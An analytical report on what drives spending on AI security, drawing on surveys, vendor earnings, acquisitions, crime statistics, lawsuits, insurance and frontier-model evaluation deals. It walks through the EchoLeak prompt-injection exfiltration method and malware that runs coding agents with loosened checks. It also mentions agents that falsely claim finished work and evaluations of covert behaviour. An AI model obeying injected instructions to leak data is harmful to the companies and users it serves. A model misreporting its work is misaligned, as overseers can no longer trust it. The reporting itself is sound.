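The surveys rank AI near the top of security priorities but differ on how much budgets are growing. In Exabeam's survey, 74 per cent of respondents expected their security budgets to grow by at least a tenth in 2026. ETR found that only 26 per cent planned an increase that large, down from 40 per cent in 2024. BCG reported that cyber spending grew by 12 per cent in 2025, while IANS found that 55 per cent of its respondents had kept budgets flat or cut them. Exabeam surveyed large organisations, which may explain part of its gap with ETR, but the two asked nearly the same question and their results are too far apart to trust either figure as a guide to budgets.

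Companies' demand for AI security can grow even when their security budgets are flat, because they can move money from other security spending. Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* covers a survey of security chiefs in retail and hospitality. Nearly 90 per cent of them expected to spend more on AI-related security, often by taking money from existing budgets. A hotel chain might, for example, postpone buying new firewalls to pay for AI usage controls.

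IANS also found that security budget growth depended most on who owns the company and how well it is doing financially. Among companies backed by venture capital, 71 per cent had raised their security budgets, compared with 52 per cent of listed companies. This supports the view that companies drive demand, since it suggests that a firm's budget depends more on its willingness and ability to spend than on any particular attacker.

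### Which threats the buyers have in mind

Security chiefs have at least three different worries about AI: outsiders attacking the company, staff accidentally giving data away, and AI agents doing more than anyone intended. The products that address these worries overlap, but only the first worry involves an opponent.

Staff come up most often as a source of risk in company surveys. In ETR's survey, 36 per cent said that keeping sensitive data out of AI prompts was their hardest data-protection problem, twice the share that named the next most common one. Respondents saw the greatest risk of exposure in shadow AI, the use of AI tools that the company hasn't approved. BCG's respondents reported an average of 25 leaks of sensitive data to generative AI tools in a year, although a few badly affected companies could have raised the average. In DNSFilter's survey, 46.1 per cent said an employee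 had connected an unapproved AI tool to the company's office software or login system, and 20.1 per cent said such a connection had caused a security incident.

An employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot only wants to finish a task, so a warning on the screen may be enough to stop them. That simplicity may be one reason these products sell. Usage control and governance platforms, the two segments aimed mostly at a company's own people and procedures, account for $708 million, or 48 per cent, of the $1,467 million that Gartner assigns to named segments in 2026.

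Agents are a newer concern. Erik Bradley, ETR's chief strategist, said that organisations worry about agents that have excessive privileges or act outside their intended context. A fifth of ETR's respondents had no security controls designed for agents, and only 3 per cent had deployed such controls broadly in live systems.

BCG reports that 89 per cent of companies experienced "AI-enabled attacks" in the past year, and that 35 per cent suffered significant operational or financial harm. The 89 per cent appears to cover both groups of threats in its chart, malicious outsiders and negligent insiders, so it may not measure outside attacks alone. The insider group includes shadow AI, leaks to AI tools and faulty code written by AI, none of which is an attack in the ordinary sense. The outsider group consists of targeted deception, malware, fraud and the exploitation of software flaws, all with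 AI's help. Most of these outside attacks would happen even if the company had no AI of its own, and a safeguard such as a prompt filter would not stop a well-written fraudulent invoice.

BCG also sorts threats by method, not by who is behind them. A fraudster and a foreign intelligence service can send the same deceptive email, and a security chief who reports it may never learn who sent it. States are missing from these answers partly because BCG's categories don't include them.

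Prompt injection is the clearest example of an outsider attacking a deployer's own AI. In 2025 Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for corporate AI, disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it would retrieve the email along with the company's own documents and follow the instructions to put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's software would then fetch the image automatically, sending the text to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

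Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that an outsider could have stolen a company's data through its assistant, but it wasn't an actual theft, and the people who found it sell security products. Gartner expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit prompt injection or weak access control, but this forecast doesn't include the number of attacks.

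Companies seem to be in no hurry to defend against prompt injection. BCG asked which AI-specific protections companies were actively using, and 70 people answered. Of their companies, 41 per cent had formal AI governance, 23 per cent monitored their agents, and fewer than 20 per cent used prompt-injection detection. Companies with seven or more protections reported serious harm from AI threats much less often than those with three or fewer. BCG treats this as encouraging, but one group had only 18 respondents and the other 26, and companies that buy many protections are probably better run in other ways.

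### Start-ups and the vendors that buy them

Gartner expects large, established vendors to keep their lead in this market's governance platforms and gateways, because these products extend systems that customers already own for managing data and software connections. Start-ups have crowded into application security and usage control, and Gartner expects larger companies to buy many of these start-ups.

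The most careful public count of suppliers is *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from the consultancy Perspective Economics. The researchers narrowed 2,537 companies to 303 that might sell security for AI. They could read the websites of 268, which they classified using a language model, with people checking a sample. Only 108 clearly sold protection for AI systems. Another 147, more than half of those classified, mainly used AI to improve ordinary security products.

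Of the 108, 66 were active in the UK, and 14 of those specialised in protecting AI. The specialists had a median of 16 staff in the country, and Perspective Economics estimated their combined revenue at £68.6 million, about 0.5 per cent of the British cyber security industry's £13.2 billion. AI security's true share is higher, because the other 52 suppliers included Microsoft, Deloitte and Palo Alto Networks, and the researchers couldn't separate those companies' income from AI security from the rest. Even so, a count of British suppliers and a global forecast were made by different people with different methods, and both estimates are around one per cent of security spending.

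CrowdStrike, one of the largest security vendors, is buying AI security companies for the sales it hopes to make later. In 2026 it agreed to acquire Dreadnode, which automates security testing of AI, and Fiddler, which records what AI agents do and why. TechCentral.ie's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9bn amid turbulent threat environment* repeats the Wall Street Journal's reported prices of $95 million and $400 million. Together these come to more than a sixth of what Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI in 2026.

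When CrowdStrike (2026) announced the Fiddler deal, it said its existing product protects agents from attack and misuse, while Fiddler's checks that they behaved as intended. It pointed out that an agent with valid credentials and approved tools can still ignore instructions or claim to have finished work it never did. Fiddler's software also tracks how much a company spends on running its agents. A customer might buy it for security, quality or cost control, and the invoice would not show which.

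CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, also linked its $43.9 billion purchase of the network security company Zscaler to AI. "Today, safety is required to let AI in," he said, according to ITPro. This fits the view that companies using AI drive demand, but Kurtz sells security to those companies. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, instead told TechCentral.ie that CrowdStrike's strategy is to sell customers everything in one package, and that the network was its biggest gap. The price is 15 times Gartner's figure for the AI security market, so very little of it can reflect demand for protecting AI systems.

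Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike's main rival, offers a better measure because it reports sales of a product made to protect companies' AI applications and agents, Prisma AIRS. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in September, executives said that Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day, within four quarters of going on general sale. None of the company's earlier products had grown so fast. By November the figure was $170 million, according to *Palo Alto Networks erreicht mit Prisma AIRS schon 170 Mio. USD jährliche* (2026), a report on the German site finanzen.net.

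Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced that the same kind of revenue from all its newer security products stood at $9.73 billion at the end of October. Prisma AIRS revenue equals 1.7 per cent of that. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said the larger figure had grown 60 per cent over a year, but 28 per cent without two recent acquisitions. Neither acquisition was an AI-security business, so AI security is not the main reason the figure is rising so fast.

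Consolidation makes demand harder to measure. CrowdStrike will sell Fiddler's software as part of its main platform, and ETR found that the share of organisations expecting to add security vendors fell from 51 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2026. A customer who renews a large subscription that includes protection for AI agents has not decided to buy AI security at any particular price, so analysts have to guess how much of the subscription to count as spending on AI security.

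### How well the money supports the view

Most of the survey evidence is about intentions. Security leaders told ETR that they would spend more on protecting AI, but almost none had rolled out controls for agents across their live systems. Exabeam's respondents said they would cut AI first if money ran short, which suggests that they don't consider it essential.

Only 0.5 per cent of DNSFilter's respondents thought their employees used more than ten AI tools for work. When the company looked at its customers' traffic on two business days in August 2026, 15.2 per cent of the organisations had connected to more than ten AI vendors. The two groups may not be the same organisations, and a connection doesn't prove that anyone used a tool for work, but a thirtyfold gap suggests that many managers don't know what they would be protecting. DNSFilter blocked 0.75 per cent of the 3.4 billion AI requests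 it processed that month. Help Net Security notes that companies may allow the traffic on purpose. If so, many of the organisations now paying for control over AI mostly want a record of its use.

Gartner sells advice to technology vendors as well as to their customers, and the announcement of its AI forecast also advertises a service that vendors can use to track their market share. BCG's article on its survey gives advice to vendors and investors. The firms' numbers could lean upwards even if nothing is invented, because clients who hope to sell AI security are more likely to pay for research on a growing market. Gartner's forecast also has no track record yet, since the firm first included securing AI in its quarterly security forecast in June 2026. Sales of Prisma AIRS give the forecast some independent support. Its $170 million in subscriptions would be about 6 per cent of a $2.8 billion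 market, which is a plausible share for a leading seller in a crowded field.

Some of the buyers may be governments. Gartner's announcement doesn't separate public from private customers, and its wider security forecast includes both, since Gartner expects government and defence bodies to be among the first to replace their firewalls with ones that can resist future quantum computers. Quartr's *Palo Alto Networks (PANW) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) also lists a $33 million contract for network security with a US cabinet agency. Among the British specialists, Advai has worked with the Ministry of Defence and the government's AI Security Institute, while Holistic AI names Starling Bank and Unilever as customers. DSIT warns that suppliers tend to advertise their most impressive clients, so these lists can't show how sales divide between public and private buyers.

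Governments can also drive private demand through the rules they set. BCG attributes the growth in security budgets to compliance requirements as well as AI, and CrowdStrike markets Fiddler to companies that will have to explain their agents' actions to auditors and regulators. The surveys don't show how many purchases result from such rules.

The main gap in Gartner's figures, for comparing the two views, is that they count products for organisations that use AI. A frontier developer that hires more guards, builds an isolated network or pays engineers to lock down its weights does most of that work itself, so little of the cost would appear in a forecast of software sales. The figures can show that deployers spend billions, but not that they spend more than developers who fear hostile states.

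Forecast growth weakens the objection that the market is still small. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects spending on securing AI to reach $16.4 billion in 2030, which implies growth of about 55 per cent a year. That would be only 4.4 per cent of all information security spending, but about a tenth of its growth between 2026 and 2030. For spending to reach that level, companies now testing AI agents would have to start relying on them, and the share of companies with broad protection for their agents would have to rise from 3 per cent to more than half.

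A single government decision could still outweigh all these purchases. The full-size SL5 data centres that Nevo proposes would cost more than Gartner expects customers worldwide to spend on securing AI in 2028, although only part of the data centres' cost would be for security.

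## The view that ordinary crime is the main driver

On the third view, companies protect their AI because of their experience with ordinary criminals. Many more organisations have paid a forged invoice or lost weeks to ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) than have knowingly encountered a foreign spy. A retailer limits which customer records its AI assistant can open because someone could sell them, and a hospital limits its assistant's access to patient records because someone could hold them to ransom.

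On this view, the buyers are largely the deployers whose spending Gartner counts, but they buy mainly because of crime. Without crime they would buy much less, whereas deployers who mainly wanted dependable products and clean audits would keep buying. The evidence comes mostly from counts of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so it supports this view only if criminals carry out most attacks and spending rises and falls with the number of attacks.

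### Who the attackers are

Microsoft, the American telecoms company Verizon, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and CERT-EU, which defends the EU's own institutions, each publish a yearly study of attacks. Microsoft (2025) summarises the picture as "Most attacks are for money, not espionage". ENISA's incident count comes from Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026), and its split by motive from cursdeguvernare.ro's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*. Verizon's espionage share is from its 2025 edition, as reported by DomainTools, a security company. The last row draws on CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*.

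| Publisher | Period | What it counts | Whose data | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | 2025 | 8,257 incidents of any kind, including attacks that only slow a website | Mostly public sources, plus reports from member states and partners | Ideological 57.3%, financial 29.2%, espionage 6.3% |
| Verizon | November 2023 to October 2024 | Breaches, in which unauthorised people reach confidential data | Verizon and outside contributors | Espionage 17% |
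| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | Attacks that its incident response team investigated | Microsoft's own investigations | Financial more than half, solely espionage 4% |
| CERT-EU | 2025 | Malicious activity against EU institutions and the organisations around them | CERT-EU's own tracking | Espionage and preparation for later attacks 38%, cybercrime 30% |

The studies treat unidentified attackers differently. ENISA's three categories cover all but 7.2 per cent of incidents, which had other or unknown motives. Microsoft calculates its shares only from attacks whose motive it knows. Neither Microsoft's headline nor Verizon's shows how many attackers were unidentified.

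Verizon's newest edition is larger, covering more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Rowe's *Data breach investigations report* reports that ransomware played a part in 48 per cent of the breaches. This is strong evidence of crime, because spies rarely want to reveal themselves and demand money. One exception is Moonstone Sleet, a state-linked hacking group that has used Qilin ransomware.

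### Why the shares differ

Espionage accounts for 4 per cent of cases in one study and 38 per cent in another, mostly because the publishers count different events and cover different victims.

ENISA counts anything that disrupts or breaks into a system. Just over half of its incidents are distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it slows or fails. Political activists launch many of them against government websites, often around elections and wars. Verizon's breaches exclude these attacks, because a flood of traffic doesn't give anyone access to data. Without the ideological incidents, ENISA's figures look much more like Verizon's:

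6.3 ÷ (6.3 + 29.2) = 17.7 per cent espionage

The match with Verizon's 17 per cent is partly luck, because the two studies cover different years and regions. It still shows that much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting attacks that flood websites with traffic.

The choice of victims matters just as much. CERT-EU finds more espionage than cybercrime because spies have an obvious interest in EU institutions. Verizon's figures for a single industry can also change quickly. In manufacturing, espionage was a motive in 20 per cent of breaches in the 2025 edition, up from 3 per cent a year earlier, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Financially motivated outsiders were behind 87 per cent in the same edition. The two figures total more than 100 per cent because an attack can have more than one motive.

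Microsoft's 4 per cent figure for espionage is probably too low. In a fuller breakdown of attacks with a known motive, Microsoft found extortion in 33 per cent, ransomware or destructive activity in 19 per cent and data theft in 37 per cent. The first two add up to 52 per cent, which is presumably the "more than half" in the headline. But "data theft" describes an action rather than a motive, and both criminals and intelligence agencies steal data. If a quarter of those thefts were espionage, spies would account for about 13 per cent of the attacks.

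Counting attacks by motive can also give a different result from counting them by attacker. North Korea places workers in foreign companies' IT jobs under false identities, and Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) lists this scheme among the activities of state actors. By motive, though, it would mostly count as financial crime. ENISA expects such cases to become harder to sort because criminals, activists and state groups increasingly use the same tools and ways of breaking in, according to Professional Security Magazine's *EU Threat Landscape*. The previous edition of ENISA's report also warned of state groups that pretend to be activists, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*.

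An ordinary company is much more likely to be attacked by a criminal than by a spy, even after generous corrections for undercounted espionage. ENISA records more than four financially motivated incidents for each case of espionage, and Verizon attributes only 17 per cent of breaches to espionage. This part of the argument for crime is sound, at least for detected attacks.

### Crime that uses AI

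Criminals increasingly use AI, but not always to attack AI systems. When they forge a voice on the telephone, for example, they are attacking the person who answers. News reports still often present criminals' use of AI as a reason to buy AI security.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received mentioned AI (2.2 per cent), and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses (4.3 per cent). The average loss in these cases was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

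The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI could confirm the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. Victims can only mention AI if they notice it, and they are less likely to notice a good fake. Some may also report AI where none was used, so the figures are best read as a record of what victims suspected.

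Most of these victims have no security budget. Americans over 60 lost about $7.7 billion in 2025, more than a third of the total, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The category that matters most to companies is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. IC3 puts losses from it at $3 billion. To stop this, a company will train its accounts staff, filter its email and check new bank details by telephone, all of which is ordinary security spending.

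Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get passwords or install malware, seems to be growing as AI writes more convincing messages. Microsoft found that phishing began 23 per cent of the intrusions it investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. However, other social engineering fell from 15 to 7 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. Together, the two rose from 22 to 30 per cent of intrusions, a much smaller increase than in phishing alone. Part of the rise in phishing may come from a change in how Microsoft sorts its cases. The percentages also don't show how many of the messages AI wrote.

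Extortion by AI is newer still. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented an attack it named JADEPUFFER, which Help Net Security calls the first automated ransomware extortion attack. Microsoft has since seen a small number of similar intrusions, but people still choose the targets and direct most complex attacks.

AI developers can see some misuse that the police can't, because it happens on their own services. Microsoft (2026) traces a progression from AI assisting attackers to attacks that run by themselves, starting with an espionage campaign that AI had helped to orchestrate, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025. Microsoft also describes Chinese state groups using AI to look for software flaws and North Korean ones using it to write malware. Developers' reports can't establish how much misuse is criminal, since a developer only knows about the customers it catches, but they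 show that criminals aren't the only ones who use AI in attacks.

This misuse creates a need for AI security at the companies whose models the criminals use, but, as with jailbreaking, outsiders bear most of the loss. Rising AI-assisted crime could therefore create a large market for email filters and identity checks but very little new spending on AI security.

### Attacks on companies' own AI

Criminals also exploit AI systems directly. In August 2025, malware called s1ngularity spread through tampered software packages that programmers download. On each infected computer, it looked for AI coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and ran them with their safety checks loosened to search for passwords and keys, which are usual targets for thieves. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

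In December 2025 Microsoft found a malicious browser extension that collected people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. It had more than 600,000 installations and affected almost 10,000 organisations. Chat histories often contain code and login details, which can make it easier to break into a company.

Microsoft also counts attacks on AI services running in its Azure cloud. Malicious links inserted into material for the AI made up 52 per cent of the activity it observed. Jailbreaks accounted for 16 per cent, abuse of agents and their tools for 12 per cent, and abuse of accounts and credentials for 10 per cent. Like BCG's categories, these are methods and don't identify the attacker. The main studies of motive mostly count attacks on ordinary systems, so concluding that criminals are behind most attacks on AI means assuming that AI systems face a similar mix of attackers. That is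 a reasonable guess for a shop or a hospital, but a poor one for a frontier developer, whose model weights interest foreign governments.

### From attacks to budgets

A company that set its security budget by counting attacks would spend it badly, because some attacks cost far more than others. The usual way to compare them is by expected yearly loss, which is the average number of attacks of each kind in a year multiplied by the average loss from each attack.

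A hypothetical company makes marine engines and lets an AI assistant search its design files. The numbers in this example are invented, but the ransomware loss matches the $6 million average cost of a data breach that IBM found among 602 organisations, as reported in ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

| Attack | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
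|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 4 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Ransomware | 0.1 (once in 10 years) | $6 million | $600,000 |
| Theft of designs by a state | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | $40 million | $800,000 |

The state causes about one attack in 200 but 40 per cent of the expected loss. Crime still costs more in total, at $1.2 million a year. If the designs were worth more than $60 million, the state would become the more expensive attacker:

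$1.2 million ÷ 0.02 = $60 million

A larger expected loss still isn't enough to decide the budget, because the company also has to ask what each measure saves. Suppose secure logins and tested backups cost $300,000 a year and prevent three quarters of the losses from crime. They save $900,000 and are an easy purchase. Moving the design files and the assistant to an isolated network costs $1.5 million a year and halves the chance that a state steals the designs. At a loss of $40 million, it saves only $400,000. The isolated network pays for itself only if the theft would cost at least $150 million:

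$1.5 million ÷ (0.02 × ½) = $150 million

When the designs are worth between $60 million and $150 million, the state is the company's costliest threat, but the company is still right to spend its money on stopping criminals. Even an accurate list of threats is therefore not enough to predict its budget. Above $150 million, the isolated network is worth buying, and if it costs five times as much as the measures against crime, most of the budget goes to defending against the state, even though it rarely attacks. Few ordinary companies hold a secret that valuable, which is the best reason to expect most of them to spend against criminals, but a frontier developer may well hold one.

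The calculation depends on the once-in-50-years estimate, the number the company is least likely to know. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, so its attacks tend to enter the statistics. Adnkronos' *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina*, an Italian account of Microsoft's 2026 findings, reports that state operations increasingly aim to keep hidden access to valuable systems for long periods. If the true frequency of state theft were three times the company's estimate, the expected loss would be $2.4 million, twice the loss from crime. The isolated network would then save $1.2 million a year, still a little less than it costs.

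ENISA's evidence shows that organisations consider losses as well as frequency. In the agency's study of security investment, representatives of organisations in critical sectors described DDoS attacks as "background noise", while ransomware dominated their concerns, cursdeguvernare.ro reported. Only 2 per cent of the activists' attacks in the previous year's edition had disrupted a service, according to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. Ransomware is less common than DDoS attacks but does far more damage. ENISA also considers financially motivated attacks the gravest threat in the short term, but it regards espionage as a significant strategic threat over the medium and long term.

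### One control against many attackers

Security purchases seldom show which attacker a company had in mind. Microsoft (2025) recommends multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and says it blocks more than 99 per cent of unauthorised access attempts. This control works the same way whether a fraudster or an intelligence officer has the stolen password. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* likewise recommends one set of basic controls for organisations of every size and industry.

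The same is true of much AI security, including the limits on agents that also guard against accidents. Microsoft's testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, mostly get in through accounts with too much access, a problem much older than AI.

Supporters of the crime view can argue that when a control protects against several threats, demand for it should be attributed to the most common one. If criminals alone cause enough loss to justify secure logins, a company would buy them even if no state ever attacked. This is often right, but the same reasoning can favour other explanations. For instance, usage control and governance platforms mostly deal with a company's own staff, so companies would still want many of them even if there were no criminals.

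Critical-infrastructure organisations face mostly activists and criminals, but in ENISA's 2026 assessment of European cybersecurity, 70 per cent of them named compliance with regulation as the main driver of their security investment, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*. The figure covers all cybersecurity, not just AI security, and organisations in less regulated industries would probably answer differently. Legislators may also have written the rules with criminals in mind, in which case crime is still an indirect reason for some of the spending.

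## The view that most demand is for preventing harm, with no attacker involved

ENISA's finding about compliance suggests that attackers don't always drive security spending. A fourth view takes this idea further for AI, holding that most demand is for preventing harm and would exist without attackers. On this view, companies pay for harm prevention because they fear being sued by injured customers, fined by regulators, refused cover by insurers or embarrassed in the press. Vendors sell much of it as AI safety, including age checks, filters for sexual images and tests for biased decisions.

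### Two episodes, from harm to safeguard

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. Her claims included wrongful death and product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods.

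As the suit became public, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide-prevention line, and a notice after an hour's use. Two Texas families sued in December 2024, and within days the company introduced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was not prepared to accept, at that early stage, the company's argument that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, and she treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

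More families sued in September 2025, including the parents of a 13-year-old in Colorado, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In October California enacted a law that requires operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. Two weeks later Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. To tell how old its users were, it combined its own age-estimating software with outside tools, including those of Persona, which verifies identities. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

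Here, harm fairly clearly led to the purchase, and no hacker was involved. It is harder to tell which pressure mattered most, because the new lawsuits, the federal inquiry and the California law all came within about six weeks. Besides paying for age checks, the company gave up the conversations of its under-18 users, who by its own account made up less than a tenth of all users.

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On the 9th X let only paying subscribers use the image feature in replies. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the 12th under a law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Indonesia and Malaysia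 blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on the 14th. That day X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Reuters reporters who tested Grok over the following weeks found that it still often complied with such requests.

X described these safeguards as its own technical measures and named no supplier, so they would not appear in a forecast of software sales like Gartner's. The case also only partly fits the phrase "no attacker", because many of the people asking for these pictures knew that the women in them had not agreed. But they didn't have to trick Grok, and a plain refusal would have stopped many of them. The most determined would have turned to jailbreaking, so the developer needs adversarial security as well.

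### How a lawsuit or a rule enters the accounts

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a simple formula for what an AI project is worth to a company that dislikes risk:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × standard deviation of returns)

The standard deviation measures how much the results might vary, and the risk aversion is a number that increases with the company's dislike of uncertainty. The expected return counts only the company's own gains and losses, so it leaves out harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it.

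Suppose, with invented figures, that a retailer's AI shopping assistant should earn $2 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and that the retailer's risk aversion is 0.5. The project is worth $1 million. The assistant also gives bad advice that costs customers $1 million a year. While nobody can sue, a safeguard against the bad advice is worth nothing to the retailer. If the courts make it pay, the expected return falls to $1 million and the project's value to zero. A safeguard that costs $300,000 and prevents 80 per cent of the harm then brings the value back up to $500,000:

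(2 − 0.2 − 0.3) − (0.5 × 2) = 0.5

The retailer would pay up to $800,000 for a product it previously had no reason to buy, and no attacker has done anything.

Rules can create demand for preventing harm before anyone is hurt. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. Providers must also meet cybersecurity requirements, so a law written largely to protect the public also creates some demand for protection against attackers. The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

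The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of people without their consent. Members of the European Parliament had pressed for the ban after the Grok images, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. The high-risk duties lead mostly to paperwork, testing and consultants' fees, often years ahead, but a developer that offers a general image generator in Europe now needs filters that work every day against users who have reason to evade them.

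### Insurance for AI agents

Insurers can demand safeguards from companies that have never been sued or visited by a regulator, but few do at present. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning it falls under existing policies for cyber incidents, professional mistakes and general liability whose wording neither includes nor excludes AI. If an accountancy firm's agent files a client's tax return wrongly, the firm's professional policy may well have to pay, even though the insurer didn't consider agents when setting the premium. Such cover creates no demand for safeguards, because the firm pays the same premium whether or not it has them.

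Insurers have started to write exclusions, which leave the risk with the customer. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which some 60 per cent of business leaders said they had slowed AI projects for fear of errors, and over 90 per cent wanted insurance tailored to AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The underwriters may be too trusting, although the two surveys used different questions and respondents.

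Insurance that explicitly covers AI would change the incentive. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask about a system's safeguards, commission simulated attacks and performance tests, and vary the premium with the results. The retailer with the shopping assistant could then apply the same formula as before. If a policy lowers its expected return by another $200,000 but cuts the standard deviation from $2 million to $1.2 million, the project is worth $700,000, more than it was without the policy. If the insurer requires an audit first, the retailer buys that too. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to owners of commercial buildings, who responded to rising premiums by replacing roofs and making other improvements to negotiate better rates.

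Insurers usually start with limited cover and extend it as they collect claims data. Trout and colleagues doubt this will work for AI agents, because the length of task that agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, so past claims soon relate to outdated technology. They think cover worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. Their evidence that customers want cover is therefore stronger than their forecast of how much insurers will sell.

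### Who pays to test frontier models

Assurance is the part of this market closest to frontier developers, and much of the money comes from the developers themselves. In September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, more than the $275 million Gartner expects customers worldwide to spend on AI governance platforms in 2026. Neither company has published how much of its investment will pay for testing Anthropic's models.

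Anthropic funds Accenture's part directly, although it would prefer the money to come from governments or a common pool in the long run. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). But METR, which evaluates frontier models, and other non-profits were discussing pilots they would run with their own resources, The Tribune reported in *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Donors therefore pay for some of the testing that developers need.

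The terms of access determine what the money buys. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. By October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described a much freer arrangement, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* set out in detail. OpenAI followed with four assessors on 16 November. The table's OpenAI rows come mainly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

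| Assessor and developer | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk team, except to customer data, legal advice and model architecture; Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
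| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
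| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements without an agreed standard.

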